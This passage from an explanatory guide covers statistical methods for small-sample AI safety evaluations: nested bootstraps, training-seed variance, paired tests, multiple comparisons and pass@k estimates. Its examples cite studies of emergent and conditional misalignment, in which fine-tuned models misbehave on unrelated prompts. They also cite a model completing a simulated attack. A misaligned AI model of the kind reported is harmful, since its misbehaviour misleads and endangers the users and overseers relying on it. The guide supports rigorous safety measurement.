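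### Which levels to hold fixed

Many experiments have more than two levels. In the phone-app tests of D'Oro and colleagues, apps contain scenarios, scenarios come in different configurations, and the agent attempts each configuration several times. A bootstrap should resample a level if the claim extends to new members of that level, and hold it fixed if the claim covers only those tested.

D'Oro and colleagues chose their 15 apps deliberately, so they hold the apps fixed. Within each app they resample scenarios, then configurations, then runs, and they weight the apps equally in the overall score. In a simulation based on their data, resampling only runs gave intervals that contained the true overall score 17% of the time. Resampling configurations as well raised this coverage to 56%, and also resampling scenarios raised it to 95%.

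The 17% coverage is so low because the simulation compared every interval with the score over all possible scenarios and configurations. Resampling runs would have been the right method for a claim about only the tested configurations. Even the complete version, with 95% coverage, does not describe the agent's performance on apps beyond the fifteen tested.

Labels on published charts often don't make clear which unit the researchers treated as independent. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* quotes an Anthropic label that attributes the error bars to "bootstrap sampling within problems" and objects that it doesn't explain what Anthropic computed. Taken literally, the label means that Anthropic held the problems fixed, so the bars would show only how much the results might vary if the same problems were run again.

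Resampling too many levels also causes problems. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) had four language models play strategy games. Each model played 20 times in each of 160 combinations of four games, ten opponent levels and four ways of informing the model about the opponent. They computed Wilson intervals that treated all runs as independent, then used a cluster bootstrap that resampled whole combinations. The cluster intervals for the four models' accuracies were a median of 4.1 times wider than the Wilson intervals.

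That ratio is close to the maximum. If all 20 runs in a combination always agreed, the design effect would be 20 and the intervals would be √20, or about 4.5, times wider. The observed ratio corresponds to a ρ of about 0.8, so rerunning the same combination added little information about other combinations.

The ratio was 7.6 for the result pooled over all four models. Pooling puts 80 runs in each combination instead of 20, which raises the maximum ratio to √80 = 8.9. This explains the higher ratio better than Zhang and Sarkar's explanation, which is that the pooled sample covers the most combinations.

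However, the researchers designed the 160 combinations as a complete grid rather than sampling them at random. For a claim about accuracy on this grid, the combinations should stay fixed, and the correct interval is even narrower than the Wilson interval. The wide intervals are appropriate for a claim about other games only if these four games are typical of them. Zhang and Sarkar's figures show the wider of the two intervals, which is the cautious choice if readers are likely to generalise.

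Sometimes the scenarios are a random sample from a finite list, such as 10 of 40 scenarios in a test suite, and the target quantity is the rate over the whole list. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives a variance formula for this case in a study of models that grade other models' answers. For a list of L scenarios with N runs in each of M sampled ones, a simplified version is

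Var = ((1 − M/L) × B + W/N)/M.

The between-scenario part disappears if M = L, and the formula approaches the one for new scenarios as L grows. In the 60-run example, drawing the 10 scenarios from a list of 40 would give a standard error of 8.8 percentage points, compared with 10.1 for an unlimited supply.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates all the levels together. A simple version gives each scenario its own log-odds of showing the behaviour and assumes they follow a normal distribution across scenarios. It then estimates the average and spread of that distribution from the data, along with each scenario's rate. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework of this kind from AISI, designed for expensive tests with a nested structure.

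Unlike a bootstrap, such a model estimates a rate above zero for a scenario with 0 of 6. Suppose the rates in the 60-run example follow a beta distribution with a mean of 15% and an intraclass correlation of 0.69. Bayes' rule then estimates the rate at 1% for each scenario with 0 of 6, 63% for the one with 4 of 6, and 78% for the one with 5 of 6. Each estimate lies between the observed proportion and the overall average.

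*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap. In an agent test, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data used. Its estimates were also less biased in question-and-answer tests.

Stability alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because pulling estimates towards an average makes them more stable even when the average is a poor guide. With only ten scenarios, the estimated spread between scenarios depends noticeably on the prior. The assumed shape of the distribution also matters, since eight scenarios at zero and two above 60% look more like two separate groups than a normal distribution. Hierarchical models are most useful with dozens of scenarios and uneven numbers of runs, where they also estimate individual scenarios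 better than the raw proportions.

### Thousands of answers from three trained models

Training adds another level of variation. Suppose a researcher trains S models with the same recipe and different seeds, then collects R answers from each. If the answers within a model are independent, the variance of the overall proportion is (T + W/R)/S, where T is the variance of the true rates across training runs and W is now the average variance of one answer within a model. If all the models answer the same prompts, the choice of prompts adds variance that training more models does not remove.

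Suppose the average rate is 15%, the standard deviation between training runs is 5 percentage points, and the researcher collects 700 answers from each of three models, each trained in a separate run. Treating all 2,100 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.8 points. Accounting for the variation between runs raises it to 3.0 points. Collecting unlimited answers from the same three models would lower this only to 2.9 points, because nearly all of the error comes from the differences between models.

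*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning (further training) on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics. After such training with three seeds, a judge model classified 27.7% of 2,100 answers as misaligned. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval would be about 25.8% to 29.6%. Nadaf's interval is 21.3% to 34.6%, about three and a half times as wide.

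Nadaf treats prompts as the unit of inference because answers to the same prompt resemble one another. The study used 83 prompts, with 50 answers per model to each of the eight main prompts and four to each of the others. Resampling only the prompts can't measure how much the result would change with retraining, because every resample contains the same three models.

In the same study, removing certain directions from the model's internal activations during fine-tuning led to no misaligned answers on the 83 prompts. If each prompt either always or never provokes misalignment, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the share of new prompts that provoke it is 3.5%. For a claim about the training method, the limit depends on the number of trained models. With three models and no misalignment in any of them, the upper limit on the share of training runs that produce a misaligned model is 63%.

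Retraining with a different seed can reverse the sign of a result. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on insecure code with models fine-tuned on secure code, using 12 open models, all but one of which were trained with two seeds. Insecure code lowered the alignment score of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by 0.33 points with one seed (p = 0.057) and raised it by 0.37 points with the other (p = 0.038). Only two of the 12 models showed emergent misalignment consistently.

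If the p-values come from approximately normal tests, they imply a standard error of about 0.18 points for each result. The gap of 0.70 points between the seeds is then about 2.8 times its standard error, which would be rare if both training runs had the same true effect. But this model's reversal is unusually striking, and among 11 models with two seeds, chance would produce at least one gap that large about 5% of the time. Other disagreements are weaker evidence of differences between seeds. Llama-3.1-70B counts as inconsistent because one seed gave p = 0.051 and the other p < 0.001, although both effects had the same sign.

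Some recent papers state the unit clearly. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) trains models on false facts and tests how this affects their later decisions. Some of its experiments use three training runs, each tested on 275 boards per condition. It describes the boards as repeated measurements, "not independent training replications". The three runs differ in both the seed and the false answers taught, so any variation between them combines both effects.

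In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a study of misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts, some error bars are 95% bootstrap intervals for results from three fine-tuning runs. What such bars measure depends on whether the bootstrap resamples answers or models. Resampling answers leaves out the variation between training runs, while resampling only three models usually makes the bars too short, as in the earlier example. Publishing the rate for each seed avoids this ambiguity.

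### Dividing a budget between scenarios and runs

If new scenarios cost nothing, the best design for a claim about new scenarios is one run in each. With a fixed total of n runs and N runs per scenario, there are n/N scenarios, and the variance formula becomes

(B + W/N)/(n/N) = (N × B + W)/n.

For a fixed total number of runs, the standard error is smallest with one run per scenario (N = 1) whenever scenarios differ at all. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for prompts and responses. In the 60-run example, using 60 different scenarios would have reduced the standard error from 10.1 to about 4.6 percentage points. Unlimited further runs in the original ten scenarios would have reduced it only to 9.7.

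In practice, a good scenario can take hours to write. Let a new scenario cost c_s and a run cost c_r, so that the total cost is M(c_s + N × c_r). For a fixed budget, the lowest variance comes from minimising the product of the variance and the cost:

(B + W/N)(c_s + N × c_r) = B × c_s + W × c_r + N × B × c_r + W × c_s/N.

Only the last two terms depend on N. One grows with N and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

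N = √((W/B) × (c_s/c_r)).

Repeated runs are therefore worthwhile when scenarios are expensive or outcomes within a scenario are unpredictable. In the 60-run example, W/B is about 0.46, so if a scenario costs as much as 20 runs, the best N is about 3. For almost the same cost as the original design, the researcher could run 11 scenarios 3 times each, with a standard error of 9.9 points, or 12 scenarios once each, with a standard error of 10.7 points. The original design has a standard error of 10.1 points, so the exact choice of N matters little near the optimum.

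The same formula applies to training seeds, with T in place of B and the cost of training a model in place of c_s. In the example with a standard deviation of 5 points between training runs, W/T is 50. If training one model costs as much as 5,000 answers, the best number of answers per model is √(50 × 5,000) = 500. Beyond 500 answers, the money is better saved for another training run.

Miller calculated how much repeated answers help on a test where the true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Compared with one answer per question, two answers reduce the variance by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths, and no number can reduce it by more than two thirds. He advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise. At temperature zero, the success rate on a true-or-false question can go from 70% to 100%, so variation within questions turns into variation between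 them. In his example, the between-question variance triples, and repeated answers can no longer reduce the total.

Researchers can also spend part of the budget on another level, the wording of prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analyses results on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and attributes about 80% of the variance to differences between questions. Its method pilots 30 questions, adds the other 170 available, and only then spends money on alternative wordings. This roughly halved the error. A strategy that used one wording throughout stopped improving once the questions ran out.

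For a claim about the tested scenarios only, the best plan is to make the number of runs in each scenario, n_i, proportional to √(p_i(1 − p_i)), where p_i is the scenario's true rate. This rule, known as Neyman allocation, minimizes the variance of the estimated average rate for a fixed total number of runs. That variance is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)/n_i over the scenarios, divided by M², where M is the number of scenarios. Since the true rates are unknown, *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, proposes a pilot with equal numbers of runs per scenario, followed by an allocation based on the estimated standard deviations.

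Neyman allocation based on a small pilot can work badly for rare behaviours. If the 60-run example were the pilot and the researcher had 60 more runs to allocate, about 26 would go to the scenario with 5 of 6, about 33 to the one with 4 of 6, and none to the eight scenarios with 0 of 6, so the researcher would never find out whether those eight are really safe. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work showing that Neyman allocation can do worse than an equal split after a small pilot.

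Adding one imaginary case and one imaginary non-case to each scenario before estimating its standard deviation largely prevents this. The eight clean scenarios would then each receive between five and six further runs, and the other two would receive about seven and eight. This is close to an equal split, a sensible default when a pilot has only six runs per scenario.

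## How can two rates from few trials be compared?

Many safety experiments test whether a change in conditions makes a behaviour more common. Suppose the 20-run example, with 3 cases in 20 trials, used a baseline prompt. The researcher then adds a tight deadline to the prompt, runs the model once in each of 20 new scenarios, and sees the behaviour in 9. The observed rates are 15% and 45%, a difference of 30 percentage points.

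Three common ways of judging this difference seem to disagree. The Wilson intervals for the two rates, 5.2% to 36.0% and 25.8% to 65.8%, overlap. Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from 1.5 to 53.0 points, which excludes zero. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no true difference.)

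### Newcombe's interval for the difference

Robert Newcombe published his interval in 1998. It starts from the Wilson interval for each rate. Let l and u be its limits, and A and B the baseline and deadline prompts. The limits for the difference are

lower: (p̂_B − p̂_A) − √((p̂_B − l_B)² + (u_A − p̂_A)²)

upper: (p̂_B − p̂_A) + √((u_B − p̂_B)² + (p̂_A − l_A)²).

The true difference could be smaller than the observed 30 points if B's true rate is lower than observed or A's is higher. The Wilson intervals extend 19.2 points below B's observed rate and 21.0 points above A's. Adding these distances would assume that both errors reach their limits at once, which is unlikely. The formula instead adds their squares, as with variances, and takes the square root, which gives 28.5 points. Subtracting this from 30 gives a lower limit of 1.5 points for the difference.

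According to *Statistical Methods in Recent HIV Noninferiority Trials*, Newcombe compared eleven methods, mostly with samples of 5 to 50, and found that his own had better coverage than any simple method. The Wald interval for the difference would be 3.2 to 56.8 points, but in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the coverage of such intervals fell far below the stated level in small samples.

### Why Fisher's exact test is more cautious

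Fisher's test treats the total number of cases, here 12 in 40 runs, as fixed. If the prompt makes no difference, those 12 cases are a random selection from the 40 runs. The probability that at most 3 of them come from the baseline runs is

[C(20,0)C(20,12) + C(20,1)C(20,11) + C(20,2)C(20,10) + C(20,3)C(20,9)] / C(40,12) = 4.1%.

Doubling this to allow for an equally large difference in the other direction gives 8.2%.

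With 12 cases in total, the next more extreme split is 2 against 10, which has a p-value of 1.4%. No split gives a p-value between 1.4% and 8.2%, so a test at the 5% level is in effect a test at the 1.4% level. The gap between the nominal and actual levels is smaller when averaged over all possible totals, but still large. If both prompts had a true rate of 30%, Fisher's test would give a p-value below 5% in 2.5% of experiments with 20 runs per prompt, and Newcombe's interval would exclude zero in 5.3%.

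A Bayesian analysis also shows this caution. With the uniform priors that Bowyer and colleagues use, the probability that the deadline prompt has the higher rate is 97.8%, and the probability that it has the lower rate is 2.2%. The same calculation gives Fisher's one-sided p-value of 4.1% if the priors instead favour a very high rate for the baseline prompt and a very low one for the deadline prompt, which is the opposite of what the researcher saw.

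Newcombe's interval is the better default because it also shows how large the difference might be. Fisher's test is useful when a false positive would have serious consequences, since its false-positive rate never exceeds the stated level. The researcher should choose between them before seeing the data. In this example, the evidence for a difference is modest under either method.

### Overlapping intervals

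Requiring two 95% intervals not to overlap is much stricter than testing for a difference at the 5% level. If both rates have the same standard error, SE, the intervals separate only when the observed rates differ by more than 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 SE. But the standard error of the difference is √2 × SE, so a difference of 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 SE is significant at the 5% level. The overlap check therefore has a false-positive rate of about 0.6% and misses many real differences.

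Many AI companies publish charts with bars of one standard error (SE), which can make a chance difference look real. Two such bars stop overlapping when the rates differ by 2 SE, and a difference at least that large occurs about 16% of the time when the true rates are equal. *Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination* cautions against comparing models by whether their Wilson intervals overlap, and uses Newcombe's method for differences between sets of questions.

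### Running both conditions in the same scenarios

A researcher can often run both prompts in the same 20 scenarios. Some scenarios provoke the behaviour more than others under either prompt, and this variation partly cancels in the difference. The variance of a paired difference is

Var(p̂_B − p̂_A) = [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) − 2C]/n,

where C is the covariance of the two outcomes in a scenario, equal to the probability that both show the behaviour minus p_A × p_B. Pairing reduces the variance if C is positive and increases it if C is negative.

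To estimate this variance, we count four kinds of scenario: those with the behaviour under both prompts, only under A (b scenarios), only under B (c scenarios), and under neither. The observed difference is (c − b)/n, and its estimated variance is

[(b + c)/n − ((c − b)/n)²]/n.

The totals of 3 and 9 cases don't determine the four counts. Each row below is a possible result with those totals.

| Both | Only baseline | Only deadline | Neither | Standard error | McNemar mid-p | Bonett-Price interval |
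|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 11 | 10.2 points | 0.016 | 4.8 to 49.7 points |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 10 | 12.4 points | 0.039 | 1.5 to 53.0 points |
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 16.0 points | 0.092 | −4.1 to 58.6 points |

If the rates 3 of 20 and 9 of 20 are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is 13.7 percentage points. If both rates come from the same 20 scenarios, testing the difference requires the results for each scenario, which a paper leaves out when it reports only the two totals.

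McNemar's test uses only the scenarios where the two prompts give different results. If the prompts have equal rates, each of these differences is equally likely to go either way. For a split of 1 to 7, the probability of a split at least that uneven is 2 × (1 + 8)/2⁸ = 0.070. This exact version of the test is too conservative, like Fisher's. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split, 8/2⁸, and gives 0.039.

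Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated false-positive rates for 9,595 combinations of sample size and true rates, with 10 to 100 pairs. At the 5% level, the exact test's false-positive rate averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%. The mid-p test's rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%, although theory doesn't guarantee that limit. They recommend against reporting the exact test. One of their examples, a study of 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant, also has a 1 against 7 split, so its p-values are the same.

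The Bonett-Price interval adds one imaginary scenario to each kind of disagreement before applying the Wald formula. With q_b = (b + 1)/(n + 2) and q_c = (c + 1)/(n + 2), it is

(q_c − q_b) ± 1.96 × √([q_b + q_c − (q_c − q_b)²]/(n + 2)).

For counts of 1 and 7 in 20 scenarios, q_b is 2/22 and q_c is 8/22, so the difference is 27.3 ± 25.8 percentage points. Bonett and Price (2012) report in *Adjusted Wald Confidence Interval for a Difference of Binomial Proportions* that this interval performs as well as the best available methods.

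Arawjo compared it with the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues, which jointly estimates the two rates and the correlation between outcomes. The results below come from simulated 0/1 data with 15 to 100 pairs.

| | Bonett-Price | Paired Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 97.9% | 97.4% |
| Worst coverage | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| False positives | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Real differences detected | 20.4% | 24.4% |

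Arawjo prefers Bonett-Price to the Bayesian method because it has better worst-case coverage, has a lower false-positive rate and is faster. The advantage is small. Both methods have false-positive rates well below 5%, and the Bayesian method detects more real differences. Each coverage figure for a single setting comes from 300 simulated experiments and has a standard error of almost 2 percentage points, so chance could explain part of the gap in worst-case coverage. A stronger reason to choose Bonett-Price is that anyone can compute it by hand. The percentile bootstrap is a poor choice here because its average coverage is 63% for 15 pairs and 89% for 100.

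If each scenario has several runs per prompt, the researcher should compute one difference per scenario and treat the scenario as the independent unit, as in the previous section.

### When a shared seed helps

Giving both conditions the same seed is another form of pairing. It reduces variance only if the seed fixes something that affects both outcomes in the same direction. A seed that generates the scenario usually does, because both conditions then get the same scenario.

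*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) uses a simulated economy of 100 households in which an AI system learns to set taxes, with or without a universal basic income. The seed fixes the starting conditions, later random events and the randomness in learning. Over 22 seeds, the outcomes with and without the basic income had correlations between 0.68 and 0.99. In one comparison, the basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The paired 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027, while an analysis that ignored the pairing gave −0.097 to 0.018. An experiment with independent seeds would need about 21 times as many runs to match the paired precision.

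With language models, a shared seed may fix only the random numbers used to sample text. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) gave two models the same prompt and the same random numbers. At each step, their sampler adds a random number to each possible token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. Two models with similar probabilities therefore tend to pick the same token. For two small Llama models answering multiple-choice questions in computer science, this method needed 40% fewer samples for an equally accurate comparison. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models and was essentially zero for very different ones.

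Safety experiments often compare two prompts on one model. Using the same random seed for both may add little precision, because the prompts can lead to different probabilities from the first token. Once the two texts differ, the same random numbers apply to different choices, and the rest of the texts may be unrelated. A paired analysis is then still valid but no more precise than an unpaired one. Running both prompts on the same scenarios is a more reliable way to gain precision because it doesn't require the texts to stay similar.

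Pairing still requires many seeds, each used once in each condition. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) points out that with a single training seed, one method may get a particularly good starting point by chance.

### The chance of detecting 15% against 45%

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. If the true rates are 15% and 45%, an experiment with 20 separate scenarios per prompt has 57% power with Newcombe's interval and 44% with Fisher's test. Even a threefold increase in the behaviour would therefore often go undetected. With 20 runs per prompt, Newcombe's interval excludes zero only if the observed difference is at least 25 percentage points, so when the true difference is smaller than that, every significant result overstates it.

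A standard formula gives the approximate number of runs per condition for 80% power at the 5% level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)]/(p_B − p_A)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, and 0.84 is the point below which a standard normal variable falls 80% of the time. For 15% against 45%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.375/0.09, or 33 runs per prompt. A variant that uses the average of the two rates in the test gives 36, and Fisher's test requires about 42. Smaller differences require far more runs, such as 118 per prompt for 15% against 30% and 903 for 15% against 20%.

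For a paired design, the variance of the difference in a single scenario replaces the expression in square brackets. The formula then gives 19 and 28 scenarios for the proportions in the first two rows of the table of paired results. These figures are rough because the formula relies on the normal distribution, and the strength of the pairing is usually unknown before a pilot. Fagerland and colleagues found that the mid-p test needed an average of 43 pairs for 80% power at a difference of 25 points, compared with 49 for the exact test.

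Miller advised writing at least 1,000 questions because the paired formula gave him 969. His example assumes scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Under those assumptions, his formula for pairing reduces the variance of the score difference from 1/6 to 1/12, but he used 1/9. Using 1/12 lowers the required number of questions to 727.

### Many comparisons

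A 5% false-positive rate applies to one comparison. In ten independent comparisons with no true differences, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. In twenty it is 64%. Comparing every pair among five models also takes ten comparisons, but they share data, so the probability is lower, about 29%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, each p-value must be below 0.005 to be significant. If one condition has 3 cases in 20 runs, the other then needs at least 13 for a significant difference by Fisher's test, compared with 10 for a single comparison. The difference between 3 and 9 would no longer be significant by any of the methods above.

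Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when comparisons share data. For p-values, Arawjo recommends the Romano-Wolf procedure, which estimates the dependence between comparisons by resampling, but only with at least 30 items. He prefers Shaffer's procedure for smaller samples and whenever a condition has fewer than five observations of its rarer outcome. Both criteria apply to the 20-run example. Shaffer's procedure tests the smallest p-value first and relaxes the threshold for later ones, using the fact that some combinations of equal and unequal rates are logically impossible. For intervals, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which widens each interval to a confidence level of 0.95^(1/m) for m comparisons.

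Planning fewer comparisons helps more than using a sophisticated correction for multiple comparisons. Eight models with five prompts each form 40 combinations and 780 possible pairs. Choosing one combination in advance as the baseline, and comparing the others only with it, leaves 39 comparisons. Any correction must account for every comparison the researcher made, including those left out of the paper.

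### Adding runs until a difference appears

If a researcher would report a finding at p = 0.04 but responds to p = 0.08 by running more seeds and testing again, the second test raises the chance of a false positive. Peter Armitage, C. K. McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated the effect for normally distributed data in 1969. When a researcher tests at the 5% level after each equal-sized batch and stops at the first significant result, the false-positive rate is 8.3% with two batches, 14.2% with five and 24.8% with twenty. Without a limit on the number of batches, it approaches 100%. For small counts the rates depend on the test, and a cautious one such as Fisher's exact test has a lower false-positive rate to begin with.

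The researcher can avoid the problem by choosing the number of runs in advance and testing once. If stopping early would save a lot of money, the plan can include several tests, with a stricter threshold for each. Stuart Pocock's 1977 method keeps the overall false-positive rate near 5% by using a threshold of about 0.029 for each of two planned tests, or about 0.016 for each of five.

A confidence sequence, mentioned earlier for experiments without a fixed end, is a series of intervals, one after each new observation, with at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. For paired 0/1 outcomes, we can build one from the scenarios where the prompts disagree. After m disagreements, b of them towards the baseline prompt and c towards the deadline prompt, compute

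L = 2^m × b! × c!/(m + 1)!.

This ratio, L, is the probability of the data if the true share of disagreements towards the deadline prompt is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, divided by their probability if that share is exactly one half. L starts at 1, and if the prompts have equal rates, its expected value stays at 1. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that L ever reaches 20 to 1/20, or 5%, however often the researcher checks.

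The interval contains every share that keeps the ratio below 20 when it replaces one half. For 1 against 7 it runs from 38% to 99.9%, while the Clopper-Pearson interval for a fixed number of disagreements runs from 47% to 99.7%. Being able to stop at any time also means that clear results take longer to establish. If every disagreement goes the same way, L reaches 20 after eight of them, whereas a single planned exact McNemar test is significant after six.

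For 1 against 7, L is only 3.6, so the researcher can't yet claim a difference but can add scenarios without invalidating the analysis. If the next four disagreements all went towards the deadline prompt, L would reach 26.

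## How does sampling variation in a starting pool carry into figures computed from it?

Researchers often use stored runs to calculate figures that are more practical than the rate, such as the probability that a model will misbehave at least once in ten tasks. Some of these calculations magnify the sampling error in the starting pool, and the error bars on the final figure often don't account for that error.

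In the 20-run example, the researcher saw 3 cases in 20 scenarios. To estimate the chance of at least one case in ten fresh scenarios, the researcher could repeatedly draw ten of the 20 stored outcomes with replacement and record how often the ten include at least one case. After 10,000 repetitions, the estimate is 0.80, with a simulation error of 0.4 percentage points. But another pool of 20 runs could easily have contained one case or five, and the same simulation would then have given 0.40 or 0.94.

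### Two sources of variance

Let T be the computed figure. The law of total variance splits its variance into two parts:

Var(T) = E[Var(T | pool)] + Var(E[T | pool]).

The first part is the variance of T within a given pool, averaged over pools, which here is simulation noise. The second part comes from which pool the researcher drew. Resampling the same pool more times shrinks only the first part.

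If the true rate is 15%, the simulation's own error is typically 3.8 percentage points with 100 repetitions and 0.4 points with 10,000. The true standard error of the result falls only from 23.1 to 22.8 points, because almost all of it comes from sampling variation in the pool.

Figures computed from the same pool also share its error. If 3 cases in 20 is an unusually low count for this model, the estimated chances of at least one case in five, ten and fifty scenarios are all too low, so their agreement is no evidence that any of them is right.

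### Two ways to carry an interval over

The delta method multiplies the standard error of the rate by the slope of the function that turns the rate into the new figure:

SE(f(p̂)) ≈ |f′(p̂)| × SE(p̂).

The chance of at least one case in ten fresh scenarios is f(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^10, and its slope is 10(1 − p)^9. At 15% the slope is 2.32, so the standard error of 8.0 percentage points becomes 18.5 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from 0.44 to 1.17, which extends above the maximum possible probability of 1. The method treats f as a straight line, but f flattens out as it approaches 1.

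The second way is to apply the function f to the endpoints of the rate's interval. The Wilson interval of 5.2% to 36.0% becomes 0.42 to 0.99. Because f rises with p, the new interval contains the true chance exactly when the Wilson interval contains the true rate, so the two have the same coverage. The Clopper-Pearson interval becomes 0.28 to 0.99. Both new intervals are wide, so 20 runs establish little about a batch of ten.

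Transforming the end points of the rate's confidence interval also works when the pool contains no cases, where the delta method gives a standard error of zero. If 20 scenarios produce no cases, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the rate is 13.9%, which gives an upper limit of 78% on the chance of at least one case in the next ten scenarios.

The delta method is more useful for figures that combine several rates, where there is no single pair of end points to transform. In the comparison of a baseline prompt (3 of 20) with a deadline prompt (9 of 20), the behaviour was three times as common under the deadline. Ratios behave better on a log scale, where the slope of ln p is 1/p. The variance of the log of one observed rate is therefore about (1 − p̂)/k, where k is the number of cases, and the variances of the two independent rates add:

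SE(ln ratio) = √(0.85/3 + 0.55/9) = 0.587.

Converting back from logs gives an interval of 0.95 to 9.5 for the ratio. Most of the variance comes from the three baseline cases, so extra baseline runs would narrow the interval more than extra deadline runs.

### Bias and the pass@k formula

Substituting the observed proportion into f gives 0.80 for the 20-run example, but estimates made this way are too low on average. Because f flattens out, a count that is too low lowers the estimate more than a count that is too high by the same amount raises it. If the true rate is 15%, the true chance is 0.80, but the substituted estimate averages 0.72 over repeated experiments.

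Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced an unbiased alternative in 2021 for scoring computer programs written by language models. They called the quantity pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes a test. In a safety experiment, the "pass" is usually the unwanted behaviour. The estimate is the share of all possible sets of k runs from the pool that contain at least one case:

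1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where n is the number of runs and c the number of cases. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten of 20 runs, and 19,448 of them avoid all three cases, so the estimate is 0.89.

The variance of this estimate has an exact formula, which Milletarì and Kundu derive. With q = 1 − p, it is

Σ [C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r)/C(n, k)] × (q^(2k − r) − q^(2k)), summed over r from 1 to k.

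The fraction is the probability that two randomly chosen sets of k runs have exactly r runs in common. Two such sets contain 2k − r different runs, which are all clean with probability q^(2k − r). If the sets shared no runs, that probability would be q^(2k). The difference between the two probabilities is the covariance due to the shared runs.

In the 20-run example, setting p to 15% gives an exact standard error of 22.4 percentage points, so the delta method's 18.5 points is about a sixth too small. The unbiased formula removes a bias of 8 points but leaves the 22.4-point random error, so its typical total error is only slightly smaller than that of substitution (22 points against 24). The transformed Wilson interval suits either estimate, because adding and subtracting 1.96 exact standard errors would again give an upper limit above 1.

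A related measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts succeed. Its unbiased estimate is C(c, k)/C(n, k), while substituting the observed rate overestimates pass^k on average. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. For two completions in two attempts, substitution gives 0.30², or 9%, and the unbiased formula gives 3/45, or 6.7%. For four in four, the unbiased estimate is zero because the pool has only three successes, although a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts can succeed four times in a row. Milletarì and Kundu warn that substitution can have the smaller standard error and still be less accurate, because a standard error does not include bias.

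The choice of measure can change the result of a comparison. Milletarì and Kundu compared a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after further training on business tasks, with about 100 tasks in each of five settings. Training raised the average success rate by 4 to 15 percentage points across the settings. The 95% interval for the difference in the chance of at least one success in five attempts included zero, and with 20 attempts the two versions were almost indistinguishable. The estimated chance of succeeding every time rose more clearly. They conclude that training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve. An interval that includes zero is weak evidence that the two versions can solve the same tasks, but the overall pattern fits their conclusion.

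### Attempts in the same scenario

In the 60-run example, all nine cases came from two of the ten scenarios. Pooling all the runs gives a rate of 15%, which implies a chance of 1 − 0.85^6, or 0.62, of at least one case in six attempts.

The figure of 0.62 is a reasonable estimate for six attempts in six different fresh scenarios, but it is far too high for six attempts in the same scenario. Only two of the ten scenarios produced a case in their six attempts, so the average over scenarios is 0.20. If we count each scenario as one observation, the Wilson interval for 2 of 10 is 0.06 to 0.51, which excludes 0.62.

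By contrast, the pooled rate underestimates the chance of repeated success. It implies that two attempts in the same scenario will both show the behaviour 2.3% of the time. Estimating this chance separately in each scenario gives 67% for the one with 5 cases in 6 runs, 40% for the one with 4, and an average of 10.7% over all ten, more than four times the pooled figure. Attackers who can retry a prompt that has worked before would succeed much more often than the pooled figure suggests.

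Milletarì and Kundu therefore compute the measure for each task and then average the results. For a claim about new scenarios, the variance must also include how much the measure differs between scenarios, as it does for a plain rate.

### More attempts than the pool contains

The unbiased formula works only when k is no larger than n. An evaluator with six runs per scenario (n = 6) may still want to know what would happen in 100 attempts (k = 100), since a public model gets many more than six.

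In the 60-run example, the average chance of at least one case in 100 attempts depends almost entirely on the eight scenarios with no observed cases. If their true rates are zero, the average is 0.20. If their true rates are 2%, each has an 87% chance of at least one case, and the average is 0.89. The data are consistent with both possibilities, because 48 clean runs would not be unusual even at a true rate of 2%.

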